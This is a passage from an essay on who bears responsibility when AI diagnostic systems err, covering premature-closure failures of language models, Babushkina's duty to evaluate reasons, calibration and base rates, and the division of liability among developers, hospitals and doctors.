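These systems still fail often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, gave ten openly available models 400 real cases of chest pain from an emergency department. The best model was right about half the time, and each model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses, such as heart attacks. A low score does not show whether the failures are errors or mistakes, because bad doctors make mistakes too. Looking at how the systems fail is more useful.

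Many AI systems settle on a diagnosis too early. *CLIMB* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on patients with two equally severe conditions. The model found the condition whose signs came up first about twice as often as the other. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of evidence and never identified the patient's relapsed blood disease. AMIE behaved similarly in the Boston clinic. When its final list of possible diagnoses was wrong, further conversation had generally not improved the list, and AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues point out that studies of doctors have found both patterns.

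When a doctor fails in this way, people call it a mistake. To call the same failure in AMIE a mere error, Babushkina would need to point to a difference between AMIE and the doctor other than their pattern of reasoning. The best candidate is the requirement that an agent aim at a correct judgement. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) offer some support for this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions, and five leading models still chose one of the wrong answers 55% to 81% of the time. This looks more like producing an answer than trying to find the truth. But students also guess in exams, and the models committed to an answer less often when prompts emphasised safety.

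Babushkina's argument about tools does not settle the matter, because it assumes that tools have no beliefs and do not aim at the truth. Anyone who thinks AMIE has beliefs and aims at the truth will deny that it is merely a tool. They must still answer the second part of her argument, but that part relies on Π, who is a poor model of AMIE. Π compares an image with fixed patterns, whereas AMIE asks patients about their symptoms, considers explanations and revises them. So it is no longer true that every diagnostic AI system does nothing towards answering the patient's question.

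An explanation of what AMIE might be beyond a tool is still needed, and no accuracy score can provide it. Babushkina's account of ownership also still holds, because it depends on professional obligation as well as on the ability to be mistaken. Clinicians in the Boston study compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. A student who overlooks a symptom has made a mistake, but the supervising doctor is the one whose professional competence obliged them to catch it. AMIE could likewise make mistakes without owning a misdiagnosis, so Babushkina can reject offloading responsibility onto AI without showing that AI never makes mistakes.

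## What do users, developers and institutions owe?

If responsibility for a misdiagnosis cannot pass to the AI system, the people around the system need to know what is required of them, preferably before a patient is harmed. Debates about imputability usually start after the harm, but in *AI, decisions, and the reasons to believe*, Babushkina considers the person who is still deciding whether to act on an AI system's output. She wants that person to ask how to make sure the decision does not go wrong, while someone who thinks only about imputability will ask whether they will be to blame if it does.

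Babushkina distinguishes responsibility for a decision, which concerns its consequences, from responsibility in making it, which concerns how the person reaches the beliefs behind it. She draws this distinction because someone may sincerely intend to accept the blame, pay for the damage and live with the guilt, yet do nothing to reduce the risk.

### The dog and the wolf

Suppose you are deciding whether to take an animal home to your family. You will adopt it if it is a dog, but it may be a wolf, and you cannot see it or a picture of it. All you have is the output of a deep neural network called "Best Classification System Ever", which has processed a photograph of the animal. In Babushkina and Votsis's 2022 version of the example, the output is "85% dog, 15% wolf". The network has a high reported success rate, but you don't know that every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow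 and that it relies on the snow to identify wolves. It could do very well on similar photographs and still label a wolf in a summer meadow as a dog.

Babushkina derives a duty from this situation. Adopting the animal is the right choice only if it is a dog. You cannot change what the animal is, and you can act only on what you believe it is, so you need a good reason for your belief. The network's output is your only evidence. If the output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, you have a good reason to adopt the animal. Otherwise, you do not have enough information to choose.

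You therefore have an obligation to evaluate reasons, which means checking, before you act, whether the output is a good reason to believe what your decision depends on. If the animal later bites a child, "I thought it was a dog" will explain what you did without justifying it. "I thought the system was reliable" won't justify it either, unless you had grounds for thinking so. Babushkina considers the obligation moral because other people are vulnerable to your decision, and it includes taking reasonable precautions against being deceived. Babushkina leaves open whether you owe it to the people affected, to everyone who matters morally, or to yourself.

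Babushkina holds that nobody should use AI in decisions without another way to check the truth. In the example, a user should, in her view, look for other confirmation that the animal is a dog or accept that they are taking a moral risk.

Unlike most adoptions, treatment often cannot wait, and leaving a patient untreated is also risky. A doctor with weak evidence of pneumonia may be right to prescribe antibiotics if the patient could die without them. The obligation to evaluate reasons is more plausible if it requires the doctor to know how strong the evidence is before weighing the possible harms, but not to be nearly certain.

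### What "85% pneumonia" means

Judging the strength of the evidence requires knowing what the percentage means. Babushkina and Votsis consider a doctor whose diagnostic network returns "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis". They reject the inference that the patient most likely has pneumonia, because neither of the two natural readings of "most likely" matches what the network has calculated. A doctor who makes that inference might then proceed as if the patient does have pneumonia, and prescribe accordingly.

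Babushkina and Votsis argue that the network's output can't be read as meaning that the patient's condition closely resembles pneumonia, because the network has no concept of pneumonia. A doctor who uses the word expresses an idea of a lung disease and refers to real cases of it, including cases unlike any the doctor has seen. For the network, "pneumonia" is only a label on one set of training images. Training produces whatever pattern of features matches images to labels, even if some of those features come from the background.

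Babushkina and Votsis call "85% pneumonia" a machine concept. It shares the word "pneumonia" with the human concept but describes how well a new image fits a pattern calculated from a particular set of images.

On the other reading, 85 out of 100 patients with such an image have pneumonia. Babushkina and Votsis reply that the training images do not show how often the disease occurs, because they are not a representative sample of a population and contain no information about how cases arise over time. The conditions may also overlap, so one could not count their frequencies as if they were separate events.

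Their own interpretation comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who developed the theory of fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. On this view, the percentages express how possible each condition is, not how probable it is. In Zadeh's example, it is entirely possible that Hans will eat three eggs for breakfast (possibility 1) but not very probable (probability 0.1).

This interpretation does not fit all networks well. A patient with both pneumonia and cancer would belong fully to both sets. But if a network's scores have to add up to 100%, as in this example, it cannot give both conditions a score near 100%.

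### When a score is also a frequency

A network's scores for pneumonia are calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the patients who receive a score of 85% have the disease. Networks do not automatically produce calibrated scores, but developers can compare the scores with confirmed diagnoses and adjust them. Doctors can then learn from a score how often patients with that score have pneumonia, even if the network has no concept of the disease, just as they learn from a thermometer that has no concept of fever.

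Babushkina and Votsis can reply that the frequency holds only in context, since they insist that an output has meaning only in relation to the images behind it. Suppose, for example, that developers calibrate a network on 2,000 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. The network gives a score of 85% to 170 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia and to 30 of the 1,000 without it. Of the 200 patients with that score, 170, or 85%, have pneumonia.

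A clinic then uses the network on 2,000 of its own patients, only 5% of whom have pneumonia. If a score of 85% is equally strong evidence there, it again goes to 17% of the patients with pneumonia and 3% of those without. That is 17 of the 100 patients who have pneumonia and 57 of the 1,900 who do not. Only 17 of the 74 patients with that score, or about 23%, have the disease.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before a test by the strength of the evidence. The score is about 5.7 (17/3) times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the others. At the clinic, the odds of pneumonia before the test are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 17/3 gives odds of 17 to 57, which is again a probability of about 23%.

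A doctor at this clinic who reads the score as "most likely pneumonia" will be wrong about three times in four. The reply from context therefore succeeds against anyone who knows only the percentage. But a clinic that also knows its own rate of pneumonia can correct the figure, and a rise from 5% to 23% is a good reason to order another test. The correction becomes unreliable if the images differ as well, for instance because the clinic's X-ray machine gives healthy lungs a background that the network associates with disease. The clinic would then need to test the network on its own patients.

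In the 2025 paper, Babushkina makes the stronger claim that a belief based on such an output is not knowledge, because if the belief is correct, that is largely luck. Asking a stranger or flipping a coin can also give someone a reason to believe something, but neither is reliable. However, laboratory tests cannot guarantee a correct result either, and a doctor who has checked a network's record on similar patients is not relying on luck the way someone flipping a coin is. The difference is the checking, so the obligation to evaluate reasons still holds even if the claim about luck is too strong.

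### Paired duties

Babushkina and Votsis end with three duties for the person who makes the decision, each matched by a duty for those who build and sell the system.

| Doctors and other users should | Developers and marketers should |
|---|---|
| Understand how the system arrives at its recommendation | Describe the process realistically and not deceive users about what the system can do |
| Know the limits of the particular system, so as not to apply it to patients it does not suit | Supply a manual that describes the model, the data behind it and the range of cases it suits |
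| Avoid over-relying on the output, and interpret it alongside other diagnostic evidence | Warn users that they need this other evidence |

The duties come in pairs because users can rarely meet theirs alone. An output of "85% dog" could not reveal the problem with the snow, but a manual describing the training photographs might. In the pneumonia example, the manual would have to state that half the patients used for calibration were ill. The duty to describe the process realistically also restricts advertising. Babushkina and Votsis consider it a fundamental mistake to believe that such a network recognises things as people do, so a seller should not encourage that belief.

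The developers' three duties are all to provide information. None requires them to find out whether their network relies on snow, so developers who never checked could honestly say they knew of no such problem. Babushkina partly addresses this gap in her 2023 paper on diagnosis, where she gives developers a duty to estimate a system's limits as well as communicate them. She suggests treating a failure to do either as a breach of responsible design principles.

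### Negligence and accidents

In the 2023 paper, Babushkina also raises the possibility that doctors are negligent if they fail to use available knowledge about a diagnostic system. The paper cites a demanding list of competences from Sand and colleagues. Doctors should understand the input data, judge whether the outputs are reasonable, and monitor and report how the outputs change over time. They should also notice if their own skills are declining and tell patients about the system's error rates.

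Babushkina expects some people to avoid responsibility by calling a misdiagnosis an accident. For Babushkina, an accident is a harm that was nobody's fault and that nobody could reasonably be expected to foresee and prevent. So a harm is not an accident if it happened because someone concealed, ignored or was unwilling to obtain knowledge that could have prevented it. Babushkina thinks knowledge about the workings and limits of AI systems is available, though often not well presented to the professionals who use them.

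This clearly applies to a hospital that fails to pass on a manufacturer's warning. It applies less clearly to the radiologist who deferred to a more accurate system and missed a malignant tumour. The radiologist had no sign that the system was wrong about this X-ray. If no manual or reasonable test could have revealed the problem, and ordering a biopsy at every disagreement would have been excessive, the death may be an accident even by Babushkina's definition. Negligence also has to affect the outcome. A doctor who never opened the manual was careless, but that did not cause the misdiagnosis if the manual contained nothing relevant.

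### The hospital's share

The table has no column for hospitals. The 2023 paper mentions that people might attribute a misdiagnosis to researchers, developers, businesses or the hospital administrators who decide to adopt a system. But Babushkina sets these approaches aside, saying that each needs its own investigation. The 2025 paper takes the standpoint of the individual decision-maker.

Babushkina's more recent publications do not appear, from their titles, to offer a new account of institutional responsibility, although her University of Twente staff page shows only selected work. The university's *Philosophy Staff Publications* lists two papers from 2026, one about authenticity and "simulated narratives" and another, with a colleague, about the limits of conversational AI in therapy.

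The gap matters because hospitals control much of what users need to meet their duties. A hospital chooses the system, decides which patients to use it on, and sets how many scans a radiologist must read in a day. In the pneumonia example, the clinic is better placed than any one of its doctors to know that only 5% of its patients have the disease, and to compare scores with later diagnoses.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offer a way to include institutions. They adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a role, from causal, legal and moral responsibility. They hold that institutions can have moral duties, but only in the sense that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who can choose and understand.

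Porter and colleagues also count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, a hospital's decision to buy a faulty system can be a cause of a misdiagnosis, even though a doctor's decision came later. This gives investigators a reason to examine the hospital's decision as well as the doctor's, although being a cause is not enough to make the hospital blameworthy.

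A hospital in Shenzhen, China, has put its division of responsibility in writing. In *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a 26-bed ward where a language model suggests diagnoses in the terms of traditional Chinese medicine. Software compares each suggestion with the patient's symptoms and test results, and a doctor with at least three years' experience in the specialty must then accept, modify or reject it.

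The developers, the hospital's own AI centre and a technology company, are liable for harm directly caused by a proven design flaw, insufficient training data, or a failure to correct a known error after notification. Clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the final decision, and are liable if they skip the required checks or override a correct recommendation and harm results. The hospital must deploy the system properly, train staff, keep records for audits and ensure that staff use it only for approved purposes. If both the AI and the clinician were wrong by the prevailing standard of care, the hospital's administrators, the developers and independent experts review the case and divide the liability.

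The policy is more specific than the duties Babushkina describes, and it also assigns tasks to the hospital. Liability for insufficient training data would cover a network whose training images showed wolves only in snow. But while developers and clinicians are "liable" under the policy, the hospital is only "responsible" for its tasks, and the policy specifies no consequences if the hospital neglects them. The administrators and the developer also help to judge cases in which they may be at fault.

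The policy may even encourage over-reliance. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation is liable for the resulting harm, while one who carries out the checks and accepts a wrong recommendation may share the liability with others. A clinician who fears liability therefore has a reason to defer to the AI when in doubt. It is unknown whether clinicians do this, because Peng and colleagues mainly set out to measure nursing efficiency, clinical quality and patients' experience.

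### Could doctors become scapegoats?

Keeping a human in charge of the final decision can also be unfair to that human. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest operator may be blamed for failures they had little ability to foresee or prevent. The duties Babushkina assigns to doctors could have this effect if doctors lack the time, knowledge or authority to meet them.

Some doctors already worry about this. *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* (Razai, Al-bedaery and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 workshop with 12 general practitioners and four trainees in London. One participant used software that estimates a patient's risk of various cancers and was unsure whether to order every test it suggested. Another asked who would be accountable if an algorithm for treating high blood pressure missed a patient's narrowed kidney artery and the patient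 had a stroke. Others expected to have no time to evaluate new systems, or felt they had no say in adopting them. The participants came from a single academic group's mailing list, so the workshop is not evidence of how common these worries are among doctors.

One participant predicted that technology companies would protect themselves by listing every possible diagnosis and leaving the doctor to deal with it. This points to a weakness in the duty to warn. A company that tells doctors always to seek other evidence has formally met the duty with almost no effort and left all the work to them. A specific warning, such as that the developers did not test the system on children, would help doctors more and would be harder for the company to use to avoid blame.

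Babushkina allows users few excuses. A footnote to the 2025 paper contrasts AI with a gun to the head or a hurricane, because people who use AI remain free and can get the relevant information. They may therefore be blameworthy if they let their own knowledge deteriorate, unless someone has intentionally deceived or forced them. The same footnote draws on the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who argued that people are blameworthy even for bad habits that influence their decisions, because they can in principle revise those habits.

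The argument depends on whether users can get the information. Suppose a medical practice adopts a system with a flaw that its developers have not discovered. A doctor there is neither deceived nor forced, but cannot learn about the flaw. By Babushkina's own reasoning, the doctor should not be responsible for this ignorance, so the exceptions should also cover information that a user could not reasonably obtain.

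Lack of power is harder to classify. An employer who threatens to dismiss doctors for disagreeing with the system comes close to forcing them to accept its output. Allowing them two minutes per scan doesn't force them to accept the output, but makes it very hard to check.

Babushkina could answer that even these doctors can refuse to treat the output as settled, report that they cannot evaluate it, and ask for more time. The hospital also partly decides how much time they have. Peng and colleagues found that automation on the Shenzhen ward saved about 50 minutes of nursing work per patient per day on records and vital signs. This was a before-and-after comparison on one ward, and doctors, not nurses, check the diagnoses there. Still, a hospital that saves time with AI could use some of it to check the AI. If doctors report that they cannot check the output and the hospital changes nothing,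 it seems fair to hold its managers more responsible for the resulting harm and the doctors less responsible.

Blame is also different from the duty to explain. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not blameworthy, but he still owes the family an explanation and an apology. According to Maximilian Kiener, whom Giubilini follows, this is because the driver helped cause something he had an obligation to guard against. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it had no such obligation, and so owes no apology.

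Doctors are like the driver in this respect, because they have an obligation to protect their patients. Babushkina's view that users remain responsible is much more plausible as a claim about who owes an explanation than as a claim about blame, although the footnote does mention blame. Others owe explanations too. The radiologist can explain the decision to defer to the system, but the hospital has to explain why it bought it, and the developers have to explain which patients they tested it on.
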